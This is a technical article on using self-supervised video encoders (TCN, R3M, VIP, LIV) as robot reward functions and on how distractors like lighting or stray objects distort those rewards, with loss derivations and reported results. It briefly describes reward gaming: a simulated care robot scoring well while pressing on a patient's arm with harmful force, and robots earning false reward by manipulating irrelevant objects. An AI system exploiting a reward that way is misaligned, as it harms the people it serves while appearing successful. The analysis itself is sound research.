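# Distractor sensitivity of self-supervised video encoders used as robot reward functions

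## How a video encoder becomes a reward, and what counts as a distractor

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Some reward functions need only a camera. A neural network called an encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the reward is high when this embedding is close to that of an image or video of the finished task. The encoder has usually been trained on large collections of video, often of people handling everyday objects, but not on images of the robot's own task.

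The reward changes whenever the encoder's embedding changes, and a lamp or a stray mug may change the embedding as well as the robot's work. A distractor is anything visible that can change without affecting how well the robot is doing the task. Distractor sensitivity is how much the reward changes when only a distractor changes. Researchers disagree about how sensitive rewards built on TCN, R3M, VIP and LIV are, and about whether adjusting an encoder to people's rankings of robot videos removes that sensitivity. These four encoders learned from video largely through the timing of frames, though R3M and LIV also used text.

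### Why not write the reward by hand

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which function to use. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

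Designing a reward is difficult even for stacking two Lego bricks. In the simulated experiments of *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), an arm rewarded only for the finished stack learned nothing. The designers therefore gave rewards of 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it, with smoothly increasing rewards in between. During development, one version of the arm did not stack the bricks because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Another flipped the brick over because the code measured from the wrong point on it. A physical robot would also need extra instruments to locate the bricks.

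Language models now write much of this code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that propose a reward, train a robot on it, inspect the result and revise. A reward that is easy to learn from still tends to differ from what the designer meant, while a faithful one, such as a signal that only marks success, may give too little guidance. In one simulated care task, a robot scored well on the benchmark's own reward for scratching a patient's itch, even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. These systems also rely on a description of the environment, often its source code, which doesn't exist for a real kitchen.

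### Distance as reward

A photograph of the finished task avoids most of this work. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced VIP, define the reward as follows. Write f for the encoder, o for the current image and g for the goal image. Then

S(o; g) = −‖f(o) − f(g)‖

where the bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. S is zero when the two embeddings coincide and more negative the further apart they are. This is the goal-image reward. In their experiments Ma and colleagues pay the robot for the change in S from one frame to the next:

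R(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) = S(oₜ₊₁; g) − S(oₜ; g)

A step that brings the embedding closer to the goal receives a positive reward, and a step that moves it away receives a negative one. Without discounting, the rewards over an attempt add up to the final S minus the initial S, so the rewards for a detour and the return from it cancel out.

A distractor can shrink the reward for completing a task, and it can also produce reward when the robot has done nothing. Suppose, as a simplification, that the task and a lamp move the embedding in perpendicular directions. The task part of the gap to the goal embedding is 3 at the start and 0 at the end. The lamp was off in the goal photograph but is on today, which adds a constant gap of 4. By Pythagoras, the distance falls from 5 to 4 over the whole task instead of from 3 to 0, so the robot receives 1 unit of reward for completing the task perfectly instead of 3.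 If someone switches the lamp off before the robot moves, the distance drops from 5 to 3 and the robot receives 2 units for standing still, twice what it would have received for finishing the task with the lamp on. A robot that can reach a distractor also has an incentive to interfere with it, since moving an irrelevant object to where it stood in the photograph increases the reward too.

Comparing against a whole expert video, and not just its last frame, gives the optimal-transport reward. Let e₁, …, e_T be the frames of the expert video and c a cost for the mismatch between two embeddings, for instance one based on the angle between them. A matching plan μ* spreads the weight of the robot's frames over the expert's frames so that the total cost is as small as possible, with every frame in either video carrying equal weight. The reward for the robot's frame at time t is the negative cost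 of its share of the plan:

r(oₜ) = − Σₛ μ*(t, s) · c(f(oₜ), f(eₛ))

Newer reward models often query a vision-language model instead. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and class VIP and LIV among those that measure distance to a goal representation, which they call the most direct way to anchor a progress score. This approach is also the most exposed to distractors, because nothing between the embedding and the reward can filter out irrelevant information.

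### From rankings to a training loss

People can often tell which of two attempts is better without being able to write down why. A preference ranking is a person's, or a simulated person's, ordering of two or more robot videos by how good they are. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which they preferred; a typical answer took three to five seconds. To turn such answers into a training signal they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, the model gives the probability that the person prefers A to B as

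P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Only the difference between the two totals matters, as with the Elo ratings of two chess players. Equal totals give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 2 about 0.88. The training loss is −log P for the clip the person chose. The loss is about 0.31 if that clip leads by 1 and about 1.31 if it trails by 1, in which case training pushes the totals towards the opposite order. A longer ranking is split into pairs, so three ranked videos give three comparisons, as in the T-REX method of Brown, Goo and colleagues (*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, 2019). The approach has hardly changed since, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents it as the standard framework.

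The formula can train either a reward model or an encoder. A direct preference reward model takes an image and outputs a reward, as above. Training a preference-tuned encoder instead replaces the reward totals in the formula with negative embedding distances between videos, so the loss changes the embedding itself. The reward is again a distance, measured in the adjusted embedding. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in its method, RAPL.

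### Three faults on one table

In one of Tian and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot arm has to push two objects across a table into a marked region, and a person wants them pushed together, not one after the other. A reward for this task can go wrong in three ways.

The reward may be sensitive to distractors, meaning that it gives different scores to two videos of the same push because one has a new shadow on the table or a bumped camera. A person would score both videos the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, list camera shifts, lighting changes and background as things that video-based rewards can pick up in place of the task. Goal images are an obvious source of this problem. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that because an image fixes physical detail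 that a sentence leaves open, it also ties the reward to one viewpoint and one arrangement of the scene.

Preference blindness is a different fault, in which the reward fails to register something the person cares about. Suppose the arm pushes the objects one at a time, which the person dislikes. The last frame can look just like the last frame of a video the person likes, so a goal-image reward gives the full score even if the lighting never changes. Tian and colleagues observed this in a simpler toy environment, X-Magical, with an encoder other than the four named above. They fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, using 500 demonstrations to line up matching moments across videos, and rewarded closeness to the goal image. The reward was high for videos in which the objects neared the goal in a way the simulated person disliked.

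The reward may also fail to track progress at all, staying flat or wandering while the objects approach the region. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, found a clear case of this with MAE, an encoder that learned by filling in hidden patches of images. Robots learning from an optimal-transport reward on MAE embeddings had success rates near zero in all three simulated environments. When the researchers matched two expert videos of the same task, a given frame of one was about equally similar to nearly every frame of the other. Such a reward could change little with lighting simply because it changes little with anything. Distractor sensitivity therefore means little unless it is compared with how much the same reward changes as the task advances.

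What counts as a distractor also depends on the person, and a single object can have both relevant and irrelevant features. In a cluttered version of the pushing task, Tian and colleagues add cubes to the table and have the simulated person care only about rectangular blocks. They describe the cubes as irrelevant to the person's preferences, but the person's reward subtracts a tenth of the distance each cube has moved from its starting position. A cube's colour and starting position are therefore distractors, but how far it moves is not.

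A low success rate does not show which of these faults occurred, because the robot fails in much the same way whether the reward tracked a shadow, did not reflect what the person wanted or never rose. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that judging a reward by the trained robot also confuses a bad reward with a learning algorithm that failed to optimise a good one. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) raises the same difficulty. A failure of the learning algorithm is plausible, since success can vary even when the reward stays the same. When Hu and colleagues repeated a reinforcement-learning experiment in which the environment supplied the reward, and changed only the random seeds, the success rate for one encoder, R3M, moved by around 25 percent.

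Sharper tests change either the scene or the robot's behaviour and keep the other fixed. Changing the scene measures distractor sensitivity, while changing the behaviour in a way the person minds tests for preference blindness. A common check on progress is the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the learned and true rewards agree in order over a video. But Liang and colleagues note that any score that rises with time will agree with the frame order of a successful demonstration. The correlation would also have been perfect in the lamp calculation above, because the distance still fell steadily while the lamp stayed on, even though two thirds of the reward had vanished.

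### The same encoder in two jobs

Besides providing rewards, an encoder can supply embeddings to a robot's policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, for use in place of raw images. Results from one role do not carry over to the other. Hu and colleagues tested 14 encoders in both roles on 21 simulated tasks. R3M ranked first when a policy used its embeddings to copy expert actions, but second to last as the basis of an optimal-transport reward, with a success rate of 25 percent (averaged over the middle half of the runs).

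The likely reason is that a policy has trainable layers on top of the encoder, which can learn to weigh some parts of the embedding heavily and ignore others, whereas a distance has no such layers, so every part counts. Two correlations in the same study fit this explanation. Success at copying correlated with how well a single trained layer could read object and joint positions out of the embedding (in one of the environments, the correlation between the readout's error and success was −0.78). Success as a reward correlated instead with how well raw closeness between embeddings sorts photographs into categories, at 0.91 across the encoders trained on the image collection ImageNet.

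Much of the published evidence on distractors concerns the policy's encoder. In typical tests from *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026), the experimenters added a bulb in front of the robot, dimmed the room, or set a red book and a toy tower on the table, then counted how often the policy still succeeded. These tests show whether a policy copes with the change, but not whether a reward built on the same encoder would have changed. Tian and colleagues isolate the reward's encoder by giving every policy the true positions of the robot and objects, so the optimal-transport rewards they compare differ only in their encoder. Of the four encoders, only R3M appears in that comparison.

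### Four views

Ma and colleagues argue that an encoder trained on enough video of people at work learns a general representation of progress towards a goal, which transfers to robots and tasks absent from its training. Critics reply that if the training signal is frame order, or anything else that doesn't involve human feedback, the encoder can retain whatever happens to change along with the task. Tian and colleagues argue that human rankings of videos supply the missing information by reshaping the embedding around what the person cares about. A more sceptical view is that a ranking shows which video is better but not why, so an encoder can fit the rankings by relying on a distractor that happened to differ between the good and bad videos.

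## The case for rewards learned from video alone

In a video of someone opening a microwave, later frames almost always show the door further open than earlier ones. People in such videos are usually trying to get something done, so the order of the frames gives a rough measure of progress without any labeling. Ma and colleagues base their case for a general-purpose reward on this regularity.

*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea simply. If every step before the goal earns a reward of −1 and the person in the video takes the shortest route, the highest total reward still achievable from any frame is minus the number of steps left. Counting the frames left in the video therefore gives each frame's value. This only works if a single image shows how far along the task is. A hand reaching for a drawer can look just like a hand withdrawing from it later. If these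 moments come 4 steps and 1 step before the end, a model that takes a single frame as input learns to predict the average, 2.5. TCN, R3M, VIP and LIV all encode each frame separately.

The original results for these four encoders date from 2017 to 2023. Each turns frame order into a training signal in its own way.

### TCN: the same moment from two cameras

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed people pouring liquids with two smartphones at once. One phone recorded the pourer's own view while someone moved the other around freely. Each training example consists of three frames: an anchor a, a positive p that shows the same moment from the other phone, and a negative n from a different moment of the same video. Training looks for an encoder f such that

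‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where α is a safety margin, set to 0.2. The anchor and the positive differ in angle, scale, lighting, blur and background, so the encoder has to ignore these to bring them together. The negative may look almost identical to the anchor, and only something like the liquid level or the position of the hand separates the two. Of the four training methods, this one acts most directly against distractors, because the training examples change the distractors and keep the task fixed.

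Most video comes from a single camera, so Sermanet and colleagues also tried a single-view version. The positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and the negative is a frame outside a window twice as wide. This encoder is never trained on the same moment recorded under two different conditions.

For the reward, the robot's frame at time t is compared with the frame at the same time in one human demonstration. If d is the distance between their embeddings, the reward is

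r = −a·d² − b·√(c + d²)

with constants a, b and c chosen by hand. The squared part dominates when the robot is far off and the square root when it is close, which keeps the reward precise near the end.

Sermanet and colleagues used this reward to teach a robot arm to pour beads into a cup, and weighed the beads after each attempt. With the multi-view encoder, the arm poured reliably after 10 rounds of 10 attempts. It failed with the single-view encoder, which had learned from the same videos, and with features from a network trained to classify photographs.

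A matching test supports the same conclusion. Given a frame from one pouring video, the encoder had to pick the corresponding frame in another. The average timing error was 18.8 percent of the video segment for the multi-view encoder, 25.8 percent for the single-view encoder and 28.1 percent for random picks. The single-view encoder was nearly as good as the multi-view one at recognising details such as whether the hand touched the container, with 24.3 percent error against 21.4 percent. Still, the version of TCN that succeeded as a reward was the multi-view one, while the later encoders learned from ordinary single-camera video.

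### R3M: time, text and a penalty on size

*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) presents an encoder for robot policies. Its training loss has a term for each of three aims for the embedding: to capture how a scene changes over time, to focus on relevant objects, and to leave out everything else, such as backgrounds.

The time part adapts single-view TCN. It takes three frames i, j and k in order from one clip, and a frame x from another clip. With S for the negative distance between two embeddings, the loss is

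L = −log [ e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(i,x)) ]

The loss is small when i is much closer to j than to k or x. If the distances from i to j, k and x are 1, 2 and 4, the loss is about 0.35. If k is also at distance 1, the embedding no longer separates the near frame from the far one, and the loss roughly doubles to 0.72.

The language part adds a small network that takes the embeddings of a clip's first frame and a later frame, along with a written description such as "putting the apple on the plate". It scores how well the change between the frames completes the described task. Training makes the score rise as the clip goes on, and makes it higher for the clip that matches the description than for clips that show something else.

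The last part of R3M's loss penalises the size of the numbers in the embedding, which pushes many of them towards zero. A feature then has to reduce the other two losses to stay in the embedding. This is supposed to make R3M ignore backgrounds, but the penalty does not distinguish background features from others, and its weight is only 0.00001, against 1 for the time and language parts.

Nair and colleagues removed R3M's components one at a time and measured how often policies succeeded on 12 simulated tasks. Policies using the full encoder succeeded 62.4 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent without the main size penalty and 53.2 percent without language. They did not test R3M as a reward and left that question for future work. R3M did poorly as an optimal-transport reward in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but it was not designed for that use.

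### VIP: counting the steps left

Ma and colleagues designed VIP from the start to supply rewards. They treat the person in a video as an agent trying to reach the state shown in the last frame, and derive the training loss in four steps.

1. They write down the problem of finding the best behaviour for that person: collect as much reward as possible while staying close to what people in the videos actually did. Nobody can solve this directly, because a video does not record the person's actions as a robot's log would.

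2. A technique from convex optimisation, Fenchel duality, turns this into a problem about a value function V(o; g), the total future reward from frame o when the goal is g. If the same action always has the same effect, the actions drop out and only pairs of consecutive frames remain.

3. They set the reward to −1 for every frame except the goal, where it is 0. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ = 0.98 per step. A frame K steps from the goal then has the value −(1 + γ + … + γ^(K−1)), which is about −9.1 for 10 steps and −43.4 for 100, and never falls below −50.

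4. They define V(o; g) as −‖f(o) − f(g)‖, so that the encoder itself becomes the value function. Training it to predict the steps left shapes the embedding distances directly.

Write d(o) for the distance from frame o to the goal in the embedding. Let o₀ be the first frame of a clip, and o and o′ two consecutive frames further on. The final loss is

L = (1 − γ) · mean[d(o₀)] + log mean[exp(1 + γ·d(o′) − d(o))]

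The first term pulls the start of the clip towards its end. The second term pushes back. Its exponent is zero when d(o) = 1 + γ·d(o′), which means that o is exactly one discounted step further from the goal than o′. If d(o′) is 5, for example, d(o) should be 5.9. Should d(o) also be 5, the exponent is 0.9 and the exponential rises from 1 to about 2.5. Between them, the two terms should settle on distances that count the remaining steps. (One formula in the VIP paper prints the two distances in the exponent with the opposite signs. The paper's pseudocode and the later LIV paper agree with the version above.)

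Time-contrastive methods such as TCN and R3M only require that frames near in time be closer in the embedding than frames far apart, so the distance to the goal can rise even while the task is advancing. VIP instead ties every frame to the next one. Ma and colleagues prove that if the embedding distance matches the ideal value function, it falls at every step along the shortest path to the goal. Training may not achieve that match. Liu and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VIP, report that VIP's loss is unbounded and hard to optimise reliably.

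### LIV: goals in words

*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extends VIP to goals given as sentences. A second encoder embeds the sentence in the same space as the images, and three losses are available for training the two encoders.

The first, VIP-I, is the VIP loss with an image goal. VIP-L is the same loss with the sentence's embedding in place of the goal image's. The third loss is contrastive and links images to text. For a clip with last frame g and description l, it is

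L = −log [ e^c(g,l) / mean e^c(g′,l) ]

where c is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and g′ runs over the last frames of the clips in the training batch. A description should thus lie closer to the frame it describes than to the last frames of other clips. CLIP, OpenAI's widely used model of images and captions, learned from a loss of this kind, and LIV starts from CLIP's weights.

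Cosine similarity only runs from −1 to 1, so the VIP losses in LIV divide it by 1 − γ, or 0.02, to represent values as low as −50. The researchers also show that VIP-L equals the contrastive loss plus a constant when a "video" only repeats its last frame. The standard LIV loss therefore combines VIP-I with the contrastive loss. They added VIP-L during pre-training because it gave better models in early experiments.

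R3M and LIV are only loosely "self-supervised", since both learn from sentences that people wrote about the videos. Nair and colleagues list R3M as supervised in their own comparison and call only the variant without language self-supervised, whereas the LIV paper calls LIV self-supervised. VIP and TCN use no text, but TCN starts from a network trained on labelled photographs.

### Why variety should wash distractors out

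The four encoders saw very different amounts of video.

| Encoder | Training video | Amount | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN (robot pouring) | People pouring or handling cups and bottles, and robot arms moving cups, from several cameras | About 1 hour | None |
| R3M | Ego4D, first-person video of everyday activities from more than 70 locations | About 72,000 clips, 4.3 million frames | Descriptions of each clip |
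| VIP | The same Ego4D clips | The same | None |
| LIV | EPIC-KITCHENS, first-person video from home kitchens | 90,000 segments, 20 million frames | 20,000 different descriptions |

The second camera is the main reason to expect TCN's embedding to exclude lighting and background. The other three methods rely on varied training videos. Ma and colleagues hypothesise that a value function trained on a large and diverse enough set of videos will generalise to robots and tasks that are not in those videos.

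Applied to distractors, the argument runs roughly as follows. In one clip, daylight fades while someone cooks, so brightness predicts how much time has passed. In another, the cook switches on a lamp halfway through, and in most clips the light hardly changes. An encoder that used darkness as a sign of progress would do better on the first clip and worse on the second. Over tens of thousands of clips such gains and losses should roughly cancel, while an object's approach to where the person wants it remains informative in clip after clip. No single nuisance predicts time everywhere, so training gives the encoder little reason to depend on one. (Having no use for a feature is not quite the same as removing it from the embedding, however.)

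Earlier work on rewards gives this some support. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a classifier to judge whether two videos show the same task, and used its score as the robot's reward. Adding varied videos of people to a small set of robot videos raised the success rate in unseen environments and on unseen tasks by 15 to 20 percentage points. Because the classifier learned from activity labels, this gain is evidence that varied video helps but doesn't show that learning from frame order does.

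However, variety cancels only nuisances that behave differently from clip to clip, so an encoder can still learn one that correlates with time in nearly all clips. A result in the LIV paper, described below, suggests that R3M learned such a pattern.

### VIP's rewards in a simulated kitchen

Ma and colleagues tested VIP in FrankaKitchen, a simulation where a robot arm opens doors, turns knobs and switches on a light. They used 12 tasks, 3 camera positions and 3 random seeds, for a total of 108 runs per encoder. The goal image was the last frame of a demonstration in the same kitchen, so its background matched the robot's surroundings.

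In the main test, a planner chose the robot's actions instead of a learned policy. It proposed 32 sequences of 12 actions at a time, tried them in the simulator and favoured those whose final image was closest to the goal image in the embedding. This avoids much of the difficulty of judging a reward by a trained robot, because the result does not also depend on how well a learning algorithm trained the policy.

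VIP succeeded in about 30 percent of runs, and in 44 percent when the planner could try more sequences. With the larger search, the success rates of R3M and a network trained on labelled photographs often fell. A stronger search is better at finding high-reward states, so a falling success rate suggests that many of those states had little to do with the task. In a harder version, where the arm started away from the object, only VIP made real progress.

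Encoders trained on the same Ego4D frames as VIP with general-purpose image methods, including MAE, did far worse, so the data alone doesn't account for VIP's result. Another encoder was trained with a simpler loss to learn the number of steps left, but without the term that pulls the first frame towards the last. It beat the older encoders when the arm started near the object, but fell well behind VIP when the arm started farther away. VIP's advantage also seems specific to rewards, since it reached 53.6 percent and R3M 55.9 when policies used the embeddings to copy demonstrations.

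VIP could also guide reinforcement learning. Robots trained with its embeddings and reward succeeded 40 percent of the time overall, while those trained with the same embeddings but rewarded only for finishing the task solved none of the tasks.

Ma and colleagues then compared VIP's reward with the simulator's hand-written one, which uses the true positions of the robot and the objects, at each step the planner had taken in the easier version. On 8 of the 12 tasks, the two rewards were highly correlated from at least one camera, with R² as high as 0.95. This is good evidence that the reward can follow the task, given that VIP's training videos contained no robots. But it does not show how the reward behaved from the other cameras. Camera position is a distractor, and a reward that follows the task from only some angles is sensitive to it.

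Many of these failures involve measuring progress rather than handling distractors. The other encoders failed although the goal image came from the same scene, with no new lamp or stray object. VIP does better here because its reward rises more steadily. On videos of real robots completing tasks, the distance to the goal as measured by VIP rose at 24 percent of steps, compared with 32 percent for R3M and 44 percent for CLIP.

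### VIP on a real robot

The tests on a physical arm used about 20 demonstrations for each of three tasks, and 10 demonstrations plus 20 failed attempts for closing a drawer. Ma and colleagues trained policies either by plain copying, which weights all recorded steps equally, or by a reward-weighted version, which gives more weight to steps with a higher reward. A good reward should therefore emphasize decisive moments, such as grasping the edge of a towel. Each policy then made 10 attempts, and the figures are success rates in percent.

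| Task | VIP, reward-weighted | VIP, plain copying | R3M, reward-weighted | R3M, plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Push a bottle | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Place a toy melon on a plate | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The VIP and R3M policies use different embeddings as well as different rewards, so it is fairer to compare how much each gained from its reward. Averaged over the four tasks, VIP's reward added 52.5 percentage points to the success rate and R3M's added 22.5, with all of R3M's gain coming from the two pushing tasks. With only 10 attempts per cell, small differences mean little, but the towel and melon results are hard to attribute to chance.

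Ma and colleagues also trained VIP from scratch using only the robot's own demonstrations. The resulting policies failed every attempt, and nearly all of them triggered the safety stop. They attribute the failures to overfitting on so few videos, which fits their view that VIP's success comes from broad pre-training.

Object positions varied between attempts, but the camera stayed in one place, and the goal embedding was an average over the final frames of demonstrations on the same table. A reward quite sensitive to lighting or background could still have produced these numbers.

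### LIV's rewards, and what R3M's language score responds to

In the LIV paper, Ma and colleagues first plot the distance to the goal over time and show it falling in videos of people and robots absent from training. In a video of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, the distance rose temporarily when the robot lifted the hat unnecessarily high. In videos of a robot opening a fridge and then closing it, the curves for "open the fridge" and for an image of the closed fridge moved in opposite directions. This is encouraging for robustness to distractors, because both curves come from the same frames with the same background, and only the goal differs. However, these are selected examples, and the paper also shows videos where the sentence-based reward failed to follow the task. The researchers suggest unfamiliar camera angles as one possible reason.

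In a larger test, a planner chose actions using only a sentence as the goal. On six instructions in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, LIV as released succeeded 29.7 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for CLIP and 18.3 percent for R3M's language score. On five tasks in FrankaKitchen, it succeeded 1.3 percent of the time. Fine-tuning LIV on videos from the simulations raised its success rates to 55.2 percent in Meta-World and 20.0 percent in FrankaKitchen, the best in the comparison. LIV's strongest results as a reward therefore came after in-domain training, and the case for using it off the shelf is much weaker.

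R3M's language score had outperformed LIV in FrankaKitchen, with a success rate of 8.8 percent. To find out why, the researchers replaced each instruction with a random one. Success rose to 12.1 percent, though it should have collapsed if the score measured progress on the instruction. They explain that R3M is trained to produce scores that rise with time, and frames further apart in time usually look more different, so the score came to favour any large visual change. In a kitchen where little moves except what the robot touches, seeking such changes is often enough to complete a task by accident.

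This is the closest thing in the original papers to a test of whether a reward responds to something irrelevant. It supports the critics on one point, since almost any video changes visually as time passes, and variety in the videos would not cancel that out. However, it concerns the score from R3M's language network, not the embedding distance that goal-image and optimal-transport rewards use. Language also didn't help the released version of LIV much in this kitchen, where success was 1.3 percent with the right instruction and 1.0 percent with a random one. After fine-tuning on kitchen videos, success with a random instruction fell to zero for both LIV and R3M, as it should.

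### Clutter and changed scenes

The TCN, R3M and LIV papers each report tests with clutter or altered scenes, but these measured what a robot or a model did with the embedding, not how a reward changed.

For TCN, Sermanet and colleagues trained a model to predict the joint angles a robot needs to imitate a person's pose from images of that person. They trained it with cameras at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, then tested it at 30, 90 and 150 degrees and, separately, with the camera at about half the usual distance. The errors rose but remained competitive with those of a model trained only on human-provided labels, and they call the result "somewhat robust". But the model, like a policy, had trainable layers on top of the embedding, which a distance-based reward lacks.

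Nair and colleagues tested a robot arm in a student's cluttered apartment. With 20 demonstrations per task, policies using R3M succeeded in 56 percent of attempts at five household tasks, compared with 24 percent for policies using CLIP. The demonstrations came from the same apartment, so the policies had already been trained on its clutter. The result shows that R3M's embedding keeps useful information about objects in a busy scene, but the experiment did not test what happens when the scene changes.

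The LIV experiments did change the scene. A robot trained to put single pieces of toy fruit into containers had to do three such tasks in a row, so from the second task on, the table held fruit in places the robot had never seen during training. The policy using LIV completed at least two of the three tasks in 13 of 30 attempts, and the one using R3M did so in 2 of 30. Fruit from an earlier task is a reasonable example of a distractor, but the policy again had trainable layers between the embedding and the action.

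### Frame order since 2023

More recent work has strengthened the case for frame order but cast doubt on some of the older training losses. Liu and colleagues replace the embedding distance with a network that takes two frames and predicts how far apart they are as a fraction of the whole video, with a negative sign if the pair is in reverse order. The robot's reward for each step is the predicted distance between one frame and the next, along with a signal for finishing the task. On nine of ten Meta-World tasks, robots trained this way reached nearly perfect success within 200,000 interactions, and the method outperformed both VIP and the simulator's hand-written reward. This is the strongest current evidence that frame order holds enough information for a good reward. However, the network was trained on 100 expert videos of each task, so the result is weak evidence about encoders used off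 the shelf.

*Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, 2025) compared the older losses by fine-tuning the same image-and-text model with each one on the same 132 expert attempts from Meta-World, then testing it on three held-out tasks. Given a sentence describing the goal and two moments from random or imperfect attempts, the model had to pick the moment with the higher true reward. Guessing would score 50 percent. The model scored 66.4 percent with the R3M loss (without its size penalty), 56.1 with VIP's image and text losses together, and 52.1 with LIV's loss. It scored highest, at 68.9, with a plain triplet loss, which only requires later frames to lie closer to the sentence than earlier ones.

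Roy and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent progress between methods came from differences in data and architecture. Those differences can't explain VIP's original lead over R3M, because both encoders learned from the same Ego4D clips with the same type of network. But the original tests used image goals and millions of training frames, while the new ones used sentences and a small set of simulated videos. VIP's advantage may therefore not hold outside the conditions Ma and colleagues tested.

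## Why time-based training can keep what does not matter

TCN, R3M, VIP and LIV all learn from losses that use elapsed time as a proxy for progress. But in a video of someone opening a microwave, other things change besides the door. A shadow moves across the counter, the head camera drifts to the left, and another person walks past in the background. Any of these changes can also help distinguish early frames from late ones. An encoder can therefore lower its loss by encoding any feature that changes steadily through a video, whether or not it is part of the task.

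### What counts as progress in each loss

R3M's time loss takes frames i, j and k in order from one clip and a frame x from another. If an encoder records only the position of a shadow and places j, k and x at distances 1, 3 and 3 from i, its loss is log(1 + 2e⁻²), or about 0.24. An encoder that records only the angle of a door, with the same spacing, also gets 0.24, while one that can't tell the frames apart gets 1.10. If the door stands still while a cook reaches for a plate, the door's angle is the same in j and k, but the shadow's position still differs. An encoder that already records the door's angle can then lower its loss further by recording the shadow's position too.

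The single-view version of TCN has the same weakness. The multi-view version, from Sermanet and colleagues, assumes that only the task changes between neighbouring frames, which is true only if nothing else in the room moves. Adding a second camera removes whatever the two cameras see differently, such as the drift of one of them. But a shadow on the table or a passer-by visible to both cameras appears in both recordings at the same moment and has moved by the time of the negative frame, so representing it helps the encoder tell the frames apart.

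VIP's goal is one exact image, not a state of the task. Suppose a cook shuts the microwave 20 frames before the clip ends, and after that only a shadow moves. The task is finished, but in VIP's loss the target distance from that frame to the final image is still about 16.6, the discounted count of 20 steps. The encoder can only represent that distance by recording the shadow.

Ma and colleagues also train VIP on random stretches of each video, treating the last frame of each stretch as its goal. Someone who walks through during a long video appears in neither its first nor its last frame. But if a stretch ends while they are crossing the room, their position closely tracks the time left until the goal frame. LIV has both problems because its standard loss includes VIP's.

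A theorem describes this selection exactly for a related method. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) cut a recording into segments and train a network to tell which segment each data point came from. They assume that the recording is an invertible mixture of independent sources whose distributions change from segment to segment, in sufficiently different ways. With unlimited data, the network then recovers a simple function of every source, up to a linear transformation. If only some of the sources change over time, a network with one output per changing source recovers those and leaves out the rest, regardless of which sources matter to a task. None of the four encoders trains in quite this way, so the theorem is only an analogy for them.

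### What a recorded distractor does to the reward

In the lamp calculation given earlier, a fixed distractor cut the reward for the whole task from 3 to 1, and removing it earned 2 while the robot did nothing. The same arithmetic works for single steps. Let x be the remaining task distance, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and let n be the distractor's difference from the goal image. If the embedding is (3x, 4n), the goal lies at (0, 0) and the distance to it is

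d = √(9x² + 16n²)

The reward for a step is the fall in d.

| What changes | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| x falls from 1 to 0.8, no distractor (n = 0) | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| x falls from 1 to 0.8, distractor stays (n = 1) | 5 | 4.66 | 0.34 |
| x falls from 0.2 to 0, no distractor | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| x falls from 0.2 to 0, distractor stays | 4.04 | 4 | 0.04 |
| n falls from 1 to 0.8 while x slips back from 0.8 to 1 | 4.66 | 4.39 | 0.28 |

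A fixed distractor weakens the reward signal, most of all near the end of the task, where a robot usually needs the most precision. The last fifth of the task adds 0.04 to the reward instead of 0.6. More progress still means more reward, so a perfect learner would find the same behaviour, but a little camera noise could easily hide a difference of 0.04.

A moving distractor creates false reward. In the last row, the robot undoes some of its work and still earns 0.28. If the robot cannot affect the distractor, as with a passing cloud, the false reward arrives whatever the robot does. This mostly adds noise, which the robot can average out over many attempts. If the robot can affect the distractor, as with its own shadow, it can learn behavior that earns the false reward.

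Part of the damage depends on which distance is used. With squared distance, the fixed distractor adds 16 both before and after a step, so it cancels out and no longer weakens the signal. TCN's reward partly takes this form. But squaring does not prevent false reward, and real encoders rarely keep the task and the distractor in separate coordinates as this example does.

### Fixed backgrounds and slow drift

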